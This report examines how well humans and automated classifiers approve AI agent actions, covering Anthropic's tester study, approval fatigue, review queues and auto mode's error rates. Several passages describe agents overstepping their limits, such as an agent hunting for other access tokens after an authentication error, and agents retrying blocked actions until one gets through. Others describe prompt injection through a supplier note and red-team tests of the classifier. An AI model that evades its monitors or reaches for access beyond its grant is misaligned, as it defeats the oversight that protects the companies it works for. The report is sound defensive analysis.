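Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so the dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured.

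The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while the automated check blocked 937 of them (89 per cent). Anthropic also reports how often each stopped a command that the other allowed, so readers can calculate how many commands both stopped and how many both allowed.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
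| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The middle column helps show whether a company should use both human approvers and an automated check. The testers caught six of the 116 commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been independent of the check's. Together the two stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, only six more than the check alone. The commands that the check missed were evidently hard for people to catch as well, so a person who reads prompts in this way adds little protection.

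#### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention when a person has to approve many mostly harmless actions. The Anthropic figures are consistent with this, as testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

This decline means that fewer requests are worth reviewing. If a review costs $5 and one action in 1,000 is wrong, as before, the smallest loss that justifies a review rises from about $29,400 at a catch rate of 17 per cent to $100,000 at 5 per cent. Asking the same person to review a $50,000 payment could therefore be worthwhile at nine in the morning but not by the afternoon.

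This is weaker evidence of fatigue than it appears. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people and doesn't show whether anyone's attention declined. Testers who click quickly will reach 50 prompts sooner, and they may have been careless from the start. Anthropic does not report how many testers fell into each group or how it chose the moment for the planted command.

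Interviews make it more plausible that fatigue is at least part of the explanation. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described becoming less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts, and skipping reviews when they were short of time. The study concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or delivery pressure, and does not necessarily mean that people trust the agent more. Fewer prompts might help tired reviewers, but those under delivery pressure need later deadlines.

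#### How far the result carries

With 1,053 testers, the true rate is probably between 12 and 16 per cent, so chance cannot explain the low score. The choice of test is a bigger concern, because Anthropic designed the study, sells the automated check and benefits if customers accept it. The announcement does not list the dangerous commands, so outsiders cannot judge how obvious they were.

The setting may have lowered the human score. Testers lost nothing by approving a deletion in a disposable environment, unlike a developer who deletes her own company's database, and some may have reasoned that a dangerous command could do no harm there. Knowing that they were being evaluated could instead have made them more careful than usual. The study cannot separate these effects.

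Coding prompts also differ from payment approvals. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most production approval prompts show a raw command on a single line, which is among the least informative ways to present an action. A payment approver can normally compare the invoice with an order and a delivery note, and may see 40 requests in a day rather than 50 in a coding session. But a payment to a fraudster's account looks ordinary, while the planted commands were clearly dangerous. These differences make it unsafe to assume either that a finance manager catches only 13.6 per cent of bad payments or that the manager does much better.

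Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model graded each session for harm and for whether the user had asked for the harmful action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm (comparable to deleting rows from a production database) that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of sessions with the automated check. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show the rate of harm in ordinary use.

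Despite these results, the announcement advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Anthropic's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, also warns that the automated check is no substitute for careful human review on such systems. Most of the 1,053 testers did not do the kind of review this advice calls for. For the database agent, careful review would require an engineer who expects the request, knows the table and has time to find out what depends on it.

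### Why a 97 per cent approval rate proves little

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and suggests that many users click reflexively. The experiment supports this suggestion, but the high approval rate is not evidence for it, because most requests are harmless and should be approved.

Let q be the share of requests that are bad, d the catch rate, and f the share of harmless requests that the approver refuses. The approval rate is then

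A = q × (1 − d) + (1 − q) × (1 − f).

An auditor who sees only the approval rate cannot tell how well an approver catches bad requests. Suppose one request in 1,000 is bad. An approver who refuses 3 per cent of requests at random, without reading them, approves 97 per cent and catches 3 per cent of the bad ones. Another approver who catches every bad request and also refuses 2.9 per cent of the harmless ones has the same approval rate.

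The trend is hard to interpret for the same reason. The approval rate was 93 per cent in the engineering post from March 2026. By August, users may have become less attentive, the agent may have proposed fewer bad actions, or the prompts may have come from a different mix of users and tasks.

When Claude Code asks users to approve a plan for a whole task, they reject 39 per cent of plans. So people do push back when the same product asks about something they can read and care about. However, a rejected plan is not necessarily dangerous. A developer may reject it because she prefers another design, whereas she has less reason to have a preference about a single command. Approving a plan also does not replace approving an exact action.

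Many users choose settings that keep them from ever seeing approval prompts, which is better evidence that prompts fail. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Sixty-two per cent had at least once turned prompts off altogether or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

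*Options, Not Clicks* (2026) asked 16 agent users about their habits and found that only three read consent prompts carefully. Thirteen used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away. The sample is too small for the exact proportions to mean much. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems, and in 80 of them the users had let the agent act without prompts. Those users knew the risk but accepted it to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

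In accounts payable, an "always approve this supplier" button is part of the control and needs the same scrutiny as the approvals. If Lindqvist can click it to clear his queue, he changes the policy gate's rules on his own, when he is least likely to think about them.

### Other tests of people overseeing agents

Researchers who don't sell such a product have found higher catch rates in at least one setting. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds, who each supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, including spending money, sending messages and deleting things. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, which Yan calls overreach.

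In one group, people approved or refused every action. In a second, an AI model reviewed the actions. In a third, people set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. The standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than human approval of each action, and 14.5 points less than AI review.

Yan's other figures can be used to estimate the underlying block rates. The third group wrote 140 rules, four each, so it had 35 members. Together they faced 245 overreaching actions, of which 148 ran, so the group blocked about 40 per cent. The people who approved each action must then have blocked roughly 60 per cent, and the AI reviewer roughly 54 per cent.

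People in Yan's study caught bad actions at several times the rate of Anthropic's testers, and, unlike in Anthropic's study, the AI reviewer had no visible advantage over them. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and the participants had already judged examples of each kind. They answered at most 18 prompts, too few for much fatigue to set in. More than a third of the actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious. Each of Anthropic's testers met a single bad command among many harmless ones. Bad actions are similarly rare in real approval queues, which is a reason to treat Yan's 60 per cent as optimistic.

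Yan's measure is also looser, because a participant who approved an unrequested action may have wanted it rather than approved it by mistake.

The standing rules failed largely because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which sent the decision back to themselves, and then mostly said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran, participants had approved 133, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. An "ask" rule only postpones the decision to a busier moment. If a company already knows that an agent should never delete production backups, it should set the gate to block that action.

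People can miss errors even when they are working hard to find them. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python programming tasks with an agent. Depending on the task, the agent wrote correct code, introduced a defect that made the automatic checks fail, or introduced a silent defect that the checks did not catch. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not expose the defect or misread evidence of it that they found.

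The same researchers first interviewed 12 regular users of AI tools, several of whom said they paid attention only when something broke. One recalled noticing their own inattention after an AI cited an article that did not exist. When a payment goes to the wrong account, nothing visibly breaks. The bank accepts it, the ledger balances, and the company may not learn of the mistake until the real supplier calls to ask where its money is. Approvers' confidence does not show how well they catch errors either, so a company should not substitute a survey of approvers for a count of the bad actions they catch.

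Showing approvers more information does not reliably help them catch bad actions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. When the display listed every step the agent took, with summaries in between, participants missed small errors that had large effects. A long record can make it hard for approvers to find the few facts they need to tell a right action from a wrong one.

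People can also interrupt an agent while it is working. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users approved actions automatically more often than beginners did, but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have stopped reading prompts and started watching for signs of trouble. That could be sensible in programming, where a developer can usually restore an earlier version of a file, but it would not have saved PocketOS, whose database was deleted in nine seconds.

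Nearly all of these results come from simulations and assigned exercises. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that research on overseeing AI relies largely on artificial tasks or on concepts with little supporting data. No published study appears to measure how many bad agent-proposed payments a working finance team stops, so a company that wants this figure will probably have to measure it itself.

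### Measuring a company's own approvers

The water company could test how well Lindqvist checks agent A's payments by planting requests that are wrong in known ways, each detectable from evidence he is supposed to consult.

| Planted error | Evidence that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Two digits of the bank account swapped | The supplier's confirmation of its bank details |
| An invoice the company has already paid, with a new number | The payment history |
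| Twelve pumps billed, ten delivered | The delivery note |
| A supplier whose name nearly matches an established one | The supplier register |

The executor must block every planted payment, even if Lindqvist approves it, so the gate needs a list of them that he cannot see. Each bad request should be paired with a harmless one that is identical except for the planted error. If he refuses both, he may be rejecting new suppliers in general without having noticed the problem with the account. The company should also spread the planted requests across the day at random positions. It can then compare the same person's catch rate early and late in the day, which Anthropic's experiment could not do.

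Measuring an approver's catch rate precisely takes many planted errors. If Lindqvist stops 18 of 20, his true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70 to 97 per cent. If he stops 90 of 100, the range narrows to about 83 to 94 per cent. At 40 requests a day with one planted error in every 100, reaching 100 errors takes 250 working days, or about a year. Planting one in every ten would take only 25 days, but Lindqvist would soon learn to expect errors, and his score would overstate how well he does when they are rare. Combining the results of five approvers also takes less time, but it can hide one weak approver.

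The company should report the results by type of error. If Lindqvist caught 95 per cent of the wrong quantities but only 20 per cent of the swapped digits, an average would hide how often he misses the swapped digits. Training is unlikely to make a person as good as software at comparing two account numbers, so the gate should compare them and refuse any mismatch before he sees the request. He can then focus on questions the gate cannot answer, such as whether anyone at the company wanted ten new pumps.

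## What happens when requests outnumber reviewers

Lindqvist checks 40 payment requests a day from agent A, which takes him 80 minutes at two minutes each. If the water company added nine similar agents, he would have 400 requests a day, which would take more than 13 hours to check.

The difficulty comes from the number of requests and the harm caused by waiting, not from the agents' speed in itself. Agent A may prepare an invoice in ten seconds and then wait an hour for an answer, but the wait matters little if the invoice is due in 30 days. The harm varies widely. A late payment may lose the company a small discount, whereas a database that has run out of disk space may stop working until someone approves the deletion that would free some.

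### A queue with one reviewer

A reviewer who needs two minutes per request can handle 30 an hour. Delays begin well before requests reach that rate, because they arrive unevenly and some take longer to check. In the standard model of a queue with one server, if λ requests arrive per hour and the reviewer can handle μ, the mean time from request to decision is

W = 1 / (μ − λ) hours.

With μ = 30, this gives:

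| Requests per hour | Reviewer's time in use | Mean time to decision | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 3 minutes | 0.5 |
| 20 | 67% | 6 minutes | 2 |
| 27 | 90% | 20 minutes | 9 |
| 29 | 97% | 1 hour | 29 |
| 30 or more | 100% | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

If reviewers can handle 30 requests an hour, going from 27 requests an hour to 29 triples the delay. At 40 an hour, the backlog grows by ten requests every hour, so 80 are left at the end of an eight-hour day.

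In the model, requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The reviewer takes requests in order and never takes a break or speeds up.

Review times may be more uneven than that. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a more general formula to people who review AI output. The mean wait before a review starts is

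ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × m,

where ρ is the share of the reviewer's time in use, m is the mean review time, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their mean. With c = 1, adding the review itself gives the simpler model's result. Suppose 95 per cent of reviews take one minute and the rest take 21. The mean is still two minutes, but at 27 requests an hour the mean time to a decision rises from 20 minutes to about 54.

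Agents may also submit requests in bursts or around the clock. If an agent reads the overnight mail and submits 60 requests at nine in the morning, the last one waits about two hours. An agent that submits 20 an hour around the clock produces 480 a day, twice what one reviewer can handle in eight hours.

### More reviewers, shorter reviews or fewer requests

At 29 requests an hour, adding a second reviewer to the same queue cuts the mean time from 60 minutes to about 2.6 minutes. This works only if either reviewer can decide alone, because the second reviewer adds no capacity when both must approve every request.

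*SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling agents, treats staffing and approval rules as one decision. A company that requires approval for more kinds of action also has to check that its approvers can handle the extra requests.

Shorter reviews also raise capacity, but they can let more bad actions through. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each used one of four approval screens to judge 12 agent requests, half of which broke the user's instructions.

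| What the screen showed | Median time | Bad requests approved | Legitimate requests approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 16.3 seconds | 55.0% | 91.7% |
| The exact details of the action as well | 23.4 seconds | 43.3% | 90.0% |
| Also the user's instructions and a log in time order | 38.6 seconds | 32.5% | 87.5% |
| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 33.2 seconds | 24.2% | 85.8% |

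People with the shortest screen took about half as long as those with the last screen, and approved more than twice as many bad requests. They were faster because they had less to read, so the study doesn't show what happens when someone hurries through a full screen. Rearranging the same facts saved about five seconds per decision. It may also have reduced bad approvals, but with only 20 people per screen, the results are also consistent with no reduction. Still, a company that wants faster reviews would do better to rearrange the evidence than to remove it.

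Shortening reviews can reduce capacity if the reviewer also has to correct the errors that get through. Suppose the company cuts reviews from two minutes to one, and one more payment in 20 then needs 30 minutes of correction. The average payment now takes 2.5 minutes of the reviewer's time, so capacity falls from 30 payments an hour to 24.

Reviewers may also cut their checks without being told to. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, a reviewer examines an item only if its apparent chance of error exceeds

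θ / (κ × K),

where θ is the cost of delaying the rest of the queue, κ is how quickly checking finds errors, and K is the loss from a missed one. A longer queue raises θ, so the reviewer lets riskier items through unread. In one of their examples, risky items became more common and the threshold rose from about 11 to 33 per cent. The reviewer would then wave through an item with a one-in-four chance of being wrong. This is a theoretical result about a reviewer who weighs costs consistently, and they did not test it on people.

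The remaining option is to send reviewers fewer requests. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further review, down to a minimum of 20 per cent. When the reviewer received all 125 test actions, 57 per cent of the dangerous ones got through. When software sent only the riskiest 64 per cent of actions, 42 per cent of the dangerous ones got through, even though some never reached the reviewer. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue, so it shows how extra requests could reduce safety, not how often they do.

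A company can also slow the agents down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system should add delay, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. For example, if each review takes about two minutes and an agent must stop once ten of its requests are waiting, that agent's backlog can never exceed about 20 minutes of review.

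Slowing the agents limits the backlog, but it also limits how much work they complete. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that if demand keeps growing while review capacity stays fixed, an organisation must review an ever smaller share of requests to keep the backlog bounded. If demand doubles every year, that share must halve every year.

### A company that doubled its output

The most detailed field evidence comes from programmers' reviews of pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of pull requests merged per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026.

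The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The company's total grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
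| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Over the period, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while their monthly approvals without comment roughly doubled. Most of the extra load went into approvals that left no evidence that anyone had read the code, though the reviewers may have done so.

Careful review stayed slow. Among merged changes that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge and more than about 114 hours at the peak. In 2026 that threshold was still about 73 hours. Overall merge times recovered because a smaller share of changes went through this kind of review. According to He and colleagues, the company routed work around human review and did not review any faster.

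Quality did not visibly suffer. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and AI-written changes were not disproportionately followed by bug fixes. The reviews that disappeared may have been catching little, but these measures can miss security flaws and code that is hard to maintain, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harm to quality. They also studied only one company, which placed no limits on its spending on AI tools. The stable figures offer little reassurance for a finance department, because reversing a bad code change is much easier than recovering a payment from a fraudster.

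Evidence from elsewhere is broader but harder to interpret. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged open-source pull requests written by people with AI had no outside review or comment. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61 per cent of agent-written pull requests in popular projects had no recorded review, although maintainers may have looked at them without recording it. Neither figure shows that reviewers were overloaded.

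*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations. People typically reviewed AI pull requests less often than other ones, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor. Human comments per line of code fell for every type of pull request, including those without detected AI use. This is consistent with reviewers having less time for everything, but the data do not establish the cause. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) suggest that growing volume may lead teams to adopt AI review.

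### What human review costs

The figure Pan cited in The Business Times comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which attributes 70 to 75 per cent of a banking agent's variable running costs to human oversight. Another 20 to 25 per cent goes to tokens, the units of text for which AI providers charge. McKinsey counts infrastructure and maintenance as fixed costs, so oversight is a smaller share of total running costs. McKinsey does not explain how it calculated the oversight figure or how many banks it examined, so it is best read as a consultancy's estimate.

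If the estimate is roughly right, halving human review would save about 35 per cent of variable costs, while halving the price of the model would save only 10 to 12 per cent. A manager looking for savings therefore has a strong reason to cut review first, even without a backlog. McKinsey also forecasts that risk and functional experts will review 10 to 20 per cent of an agent's runs in bank customer onboarding, but the forecast does not cover how many errors they would catch.

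### Approving a plan or a mandate

Lindqvist could approve a plan, such as "pay the 20 matched invoices due on Friday", instead of approving each payment. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* describes ACE, a system that replaces step-by-step prompts with one decision on an abstract plan. If Lindqvist needs ten minutes to review a plan covering 20 payments, he can clear 120 payments an hour instead of 30.

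*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a reviewer who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single action. For example, two swapped digits in a payment's account number would not appear in the plan. Claude Code users' 39 per cent rejection rate suggests that people do object to plans, but objecting to a plan won't correct the account number.

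*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a design guide, cites research in which people sometimes added errors when editing an agent's plan and were more helpful when supervising its execution. For the highest-risk work, it recommends that an expert also approve the plan before anything runs. Devin, a coding agent, similarly has one checkpoint for the plan and another for the finished pull request. In accounts payable, Lindqvist could approve the plan and let the policy gate compare every account number with the supplier register.

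A bounded mandate goes further and might allow an agent to pay established suppliers up to $20,000 in total this week, at their registered accounts. Lindqvist sees the limits but not the individual payments. If the gate keeps an accurate running total, the company can lose at most $20,000. But the agent could spend all of it on pumps that nobody ordered, so the company should set the limit at a loss it is willing to bear without a review.

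### Approving in batches

In a batch, Lindqvist sees all the payments on one screen and approves them together, which saves opening each request. If opening a request takes 30 seconds and checking it takes 90, then 40 separate requests take 80 minutes, while one batch of 40 takes about an hour. If he approves the batch in five minutes, he has spent 7.5 seconds on each payment, and most of the time saved has come from not checking.

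Lindqvist gives each payment less attention when he reviews them as a batch, even if the batch shows every detail. One altered account number is easy to miss among 39 correct ones. The screen should let him remove a single payment from the batch, because he may otherwise approve a doubtful one to avoid delaying the rest.

Reviewing payments in batches also lets Lindqvist compare them with each other, which may reveal a duplicate invoice or three credits to the same customer. But requests have to wait for the batch to fill. At 20 requests an hour, the first request in a batch of 40 waits about two hours.

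### Checking a random sample

A company could also hold back a random share of payments for review and release the others automatically. The reviewer sees nothing outside the sample. If the company reviews a share s of payments and the reviewer has a catch rate of d, the share of bad payments stopped is

s × d.

With a 10 per cent sample and a catch rate of 80 per cent, the company stops only 8 per cent of bad payments.

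Sampling is much better at discovering that an agent has a recurring fault. The chance that a sample includes at least one of k bad payments is about

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

A 10 per cent sample has a 10 per cent chance of including a bad payment if there is only one, and about a 65 per cent chance of including at least one if there are ten. So the company would probably catch an agent that regularly misreads freight charges, provided the reviewer recognises the error, but would usually miss a single forged invoice for $18,400. Sampling therefore suits frequent, small payments whose errors the company can afford while it finds the cause.

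The gate should choose the sample after the agent submits its request, so the agent cannot tell which payments a person will check. The results of these checks also let the company estimate how often payments are wrong, which it needs to know when setting approval thresholds.

### Refusing when nobody answers

Automatically refusing requests that nobody reviews in time protects against overloaded approvers as well as absent ones. In *SARC*'s example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to 600 seconds for a procurement manager, and the system refuses it if nobody decides in time.

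A limit this short can block a lot of legitimate work. In the single-reviewer model, the chance that a decision takes longer than t hours is

e^(−(μ − λ)t).

At 20 requests an hour, about 19 per cent of decisions would take more than ten minutes, and at 27 an hour about 61 per cent would. The share of requests refused would be lower than these figures, because each refused request leaves the queue and shortens the wait for others. But if the agent keeps resubmitting refused requests, the queue fills up again.

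Requests may expire before a reviewer sees them. The company should report expired requests separately from those a person rejected, or a shortage of reviewers could look like deliberate refusals.

*SARC* bases the time limit on how long the company could still undo the action without growing costs. This works better for an action that has already run than for one on hold, where it is more useful to measure how long the company can safely wait. Refusing a payment for new office chairs does little harm, but refusing the database agent's request to free disk space may cause an outage. An urgent request should therefore go to an on-call engineer before it expires.

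### Where approving each action still works

These substitutes are unnecessary when high-impact actions are rare. Suppose the database agent proposes deleting a production table twice a week, and an engineer spends 20 minutes on each request. That takes 40 minutes a week, and requests almost never queue. The engineer sees the exact table before the agent deletes anything and hasn't just answered 50 other requests, which matters if attention declines over a session.

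The strongest objection is that an action may look harmless even when the steps leading up to it were not. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so an approver who sees only that action has no reason to refuse. The approval screen also needs to show the user's original restriction and where the file's contents came from. Reviewers can more easily spend time on this evidence when requests are rare.

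Even a busy accounts-payable department may have few payments that need this much care. Suppose the water company makes 1,000 payments a day, of which 12 go to new or recently changed accounts. Lindqvist could spend ten minutes on each of those and two minutes on each of 30 others chosen at random. This would take three hours, whereas spending two minutes on every payment would take more than 33. No person would see the other 958 payments before the money left, so the company would depend on the gate's rules to stop errors and on reconciliation to find any that got through.

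## Using a second AI system as the approver

A second AI system could check the 958 payments a day that no person at the water company sees. Wu and colleagues report that the model that approves commands in CAPER took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision. At that speed, checking 958 payments would take less than an hour. How many bad payments a model would catch is harder to establish, as is whether it would miss the same ones as the agent or a human reviewer.

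An automated approver is a language model that receives a proposed action and outputs "allow" or "block". The fixed rules in a policy gate can compare two account numbers, but a model can also judge whether an order for ten pumps fits the user's request. Auto mode in Claude Code, the automated check that Anthropic compared with 1,053 human testers, is a detailed example.

### How auto mode decides

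Most of Claude Code's actions never reach the approving model. Anthropic's *Permission modes* explains that Claude Code first applies any rules the user or organisation has set, which can allow an action, deny it or require a person to decide. It then allows read-only actions and most edits to files in the project folder. A second model, called the classifier, reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands and requests to outside services. Because the rules come first, a company can still require a person to decide on particular commands. But the rules match the text of a command, so they can miss a dangerous command written another way.

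In Claude Code, the approver is a classifier that receives the user's messages, most of the agent's tool calls and the project's instruction file. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue for a bad action, for example by claiming that the user had already approved it. It also removes tool results because they may contain hidden instructions. An instruction planted in an invoice could therefore mislead the agent without reaching the approver directly.

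In Anthropic's tests, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request when it also received the explanations and results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest of these actions but also blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

The version Anthropic chose also has a drawback. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier cannot check whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. In accounts payable this would be a serious gap, because the approver would receive an account number but not the invoice or supplier register it came from. A company that copied the design would need trusted software to fetch those documents for the approver.

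Because the agent and the classifier both read the project's instruction file, no one person should be able to change that file alone.

By default, the classifier blocks production deployments, database migrations, mass deletion of cloud storage and the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session. It also blocks an agent from approving its own pull request or merging one that no person has approved. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log that closely resembles PocketOS, an agent hit an authentication error and began searching files for other access tokens. The classifier's rules prohibit such a search.

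A user can lift many of these blocks in conversation by naming both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, permission to force-push (overwrite a project's shared history) does not lift the block unless the user also names the branch. The permission normally covers one action, much like a single-use approval, but a model decides whether the user's words match the action, whereas an executor would compare two digests. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined happened at this step, when the classifier recognised the danger but accepted a vague request, such as "clean up the PR", as consent.

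When the agent hands a task to a second agent, the classifier checks the task before the second agent starts. Once the second agent is running, the first agent's instruction appears in place of the user's message, so any task would look authorised.

#### When it returns to a person

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If there is nobody to ask, the blocked action does not run. An action also does not run if the classifier fails to return an answer.

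These limits give a persistent agent several tries. Suppose the classifier misses 11 per cent of dangerous actions, as it did in the tester experiment, and an agent tries three different ways to reach the same harmful result. If the misses were independent, the chance that at least one attempt got through would be

1 − 0.89³ ≈ 30%.

The true figure is probably lower, since a classifier that detects one attempt is more likely to detect the next. A company should still measure how often an agent gets through after repeated attempts, as well as how often the classifier misses a single action.

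### What the published error rates show

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it blocks, the second stage reasons through the case and can overturn the decision. Anthropic's engineering post from March 2026 gives error rates for both:

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real actions beyond the user's request missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
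|---|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 10,000 | 52 | 1,000 |
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more than twice as many dangerous actions. That trade makes sense for a programmer whose agent runs hundreds of commands a day, but less so for the water company's 12 daily payments to new or recently changed accounts. If the same rates held, the strict first stage would wrongly stop about one of those payments a day, which a person could easily review.

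When dangerous actions are rare, even a false alarm rate of 0.4 per cent can mean that most alarms are false. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, 100,000 actions include 100 dangerous ones. The two stages together would stop 83 of them and also block about 400 harmless actions, so only about one block in six would be justified. A wrong block does little harm if the agent tries another route. But if every block went to a person, that person would soon come to expect blocked actions to be harmless.

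The test included only 52 real actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. The tested classifier also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, whereas the default is now Claude Sonnet 5.

#### Apollo Research's retest

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic mainly responded by giving its classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo then ran a second set that Anthropic had never seen. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those that the earlier version had caught. Anthropic reports that the miss rate across both sets fell from 12 to 7 per cent.

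The combined figure includes attacks that Anthropic had used to improve the classifier, so it may make the classifier look better than it is. If the unseen set also began at 12 per cent, the two changes would leave a miss rate of nearly 8 per cent, which suggests that most of the improvement was real. Anthropic warns that 7 per cent should not be taken as the miss rate in ordinary use, because the attacks were built to find failures. It also does not report how many attacks there were.

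In a second outside test, which Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems, because only 0.09 per cent succeeded when the models ran with permission checks bypassed, which left the classifier almost nothing to prevent.

#### The comparison of flagged sessions

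Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, unrequested serious harm was less common in auto mode (2.4 per cent) than with manual approval (6.3 per cent). The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode and because the rates are shares of flagged sessions rather than all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and ten in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 of the manual sessions and 417 of the auto mode sessions, the rates would be 6.3 and 2.4 per cent, even though the two modes had caused equal harm. Something like this could happen if a blocked attempt were enough to get a session flagged. Anthropic does not report how many sessions it flagged in each mode, so the comparison does not show which is safer.

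#### Harm that the command does not reveal

Wu and colleagues included auto mode in their comparison with CAPER. They ran it with an agent and a classifier model from other companies, so their results reflect auto mode's design more than the quality of Anthropic's models. With auto mode, 14.8 per cent of the SABER tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7 per cent for the same agent with no approval. Where a harmless-looking command ran a destructive tool, the rates were 62.7 and 71.6 per cent. These modest gains are uncertain because the agent without approval ran in different software.

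In one task, a user asked an agent to run `make migrate` to carry out a migration, a change to a database's structure. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested, but the command also deleted three tables. CAPER first ran it on a protected copy, found that the database had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and blocked it. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

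Replacing auto mode's classifier with CAPER, while keeping the same agent, approving model and software, reduced harm from hidden tools from 62.7 to 6.9 per cent. In a separate test on the same tasks, an approving model that read the whole conversation but not the command's effects still allowed harm in 17.6 per cent of tasks and blocked 61.8 per cent of the safe versions. When given only the command and its observed effects, it allowed harm in 1 per cent and blocked no safe versions. A company choosing an automated approver should therefore consider what evidence the approver receives at least as carefully as which model it uses.

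### The October rollout and the work left to people

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a safer alternative to switching off permission prompts, and recommended using it in isolated environments. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on several paid plans. On 22 October, the company announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and that Enterprise administrators would get an email before their own default changed.

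Anthropic's engineering post called auto mode a substantial improvement for users who had been skipping all permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for those who carefully reviewed every action. This distinction matters more now because the new default reaches both kinds of user.

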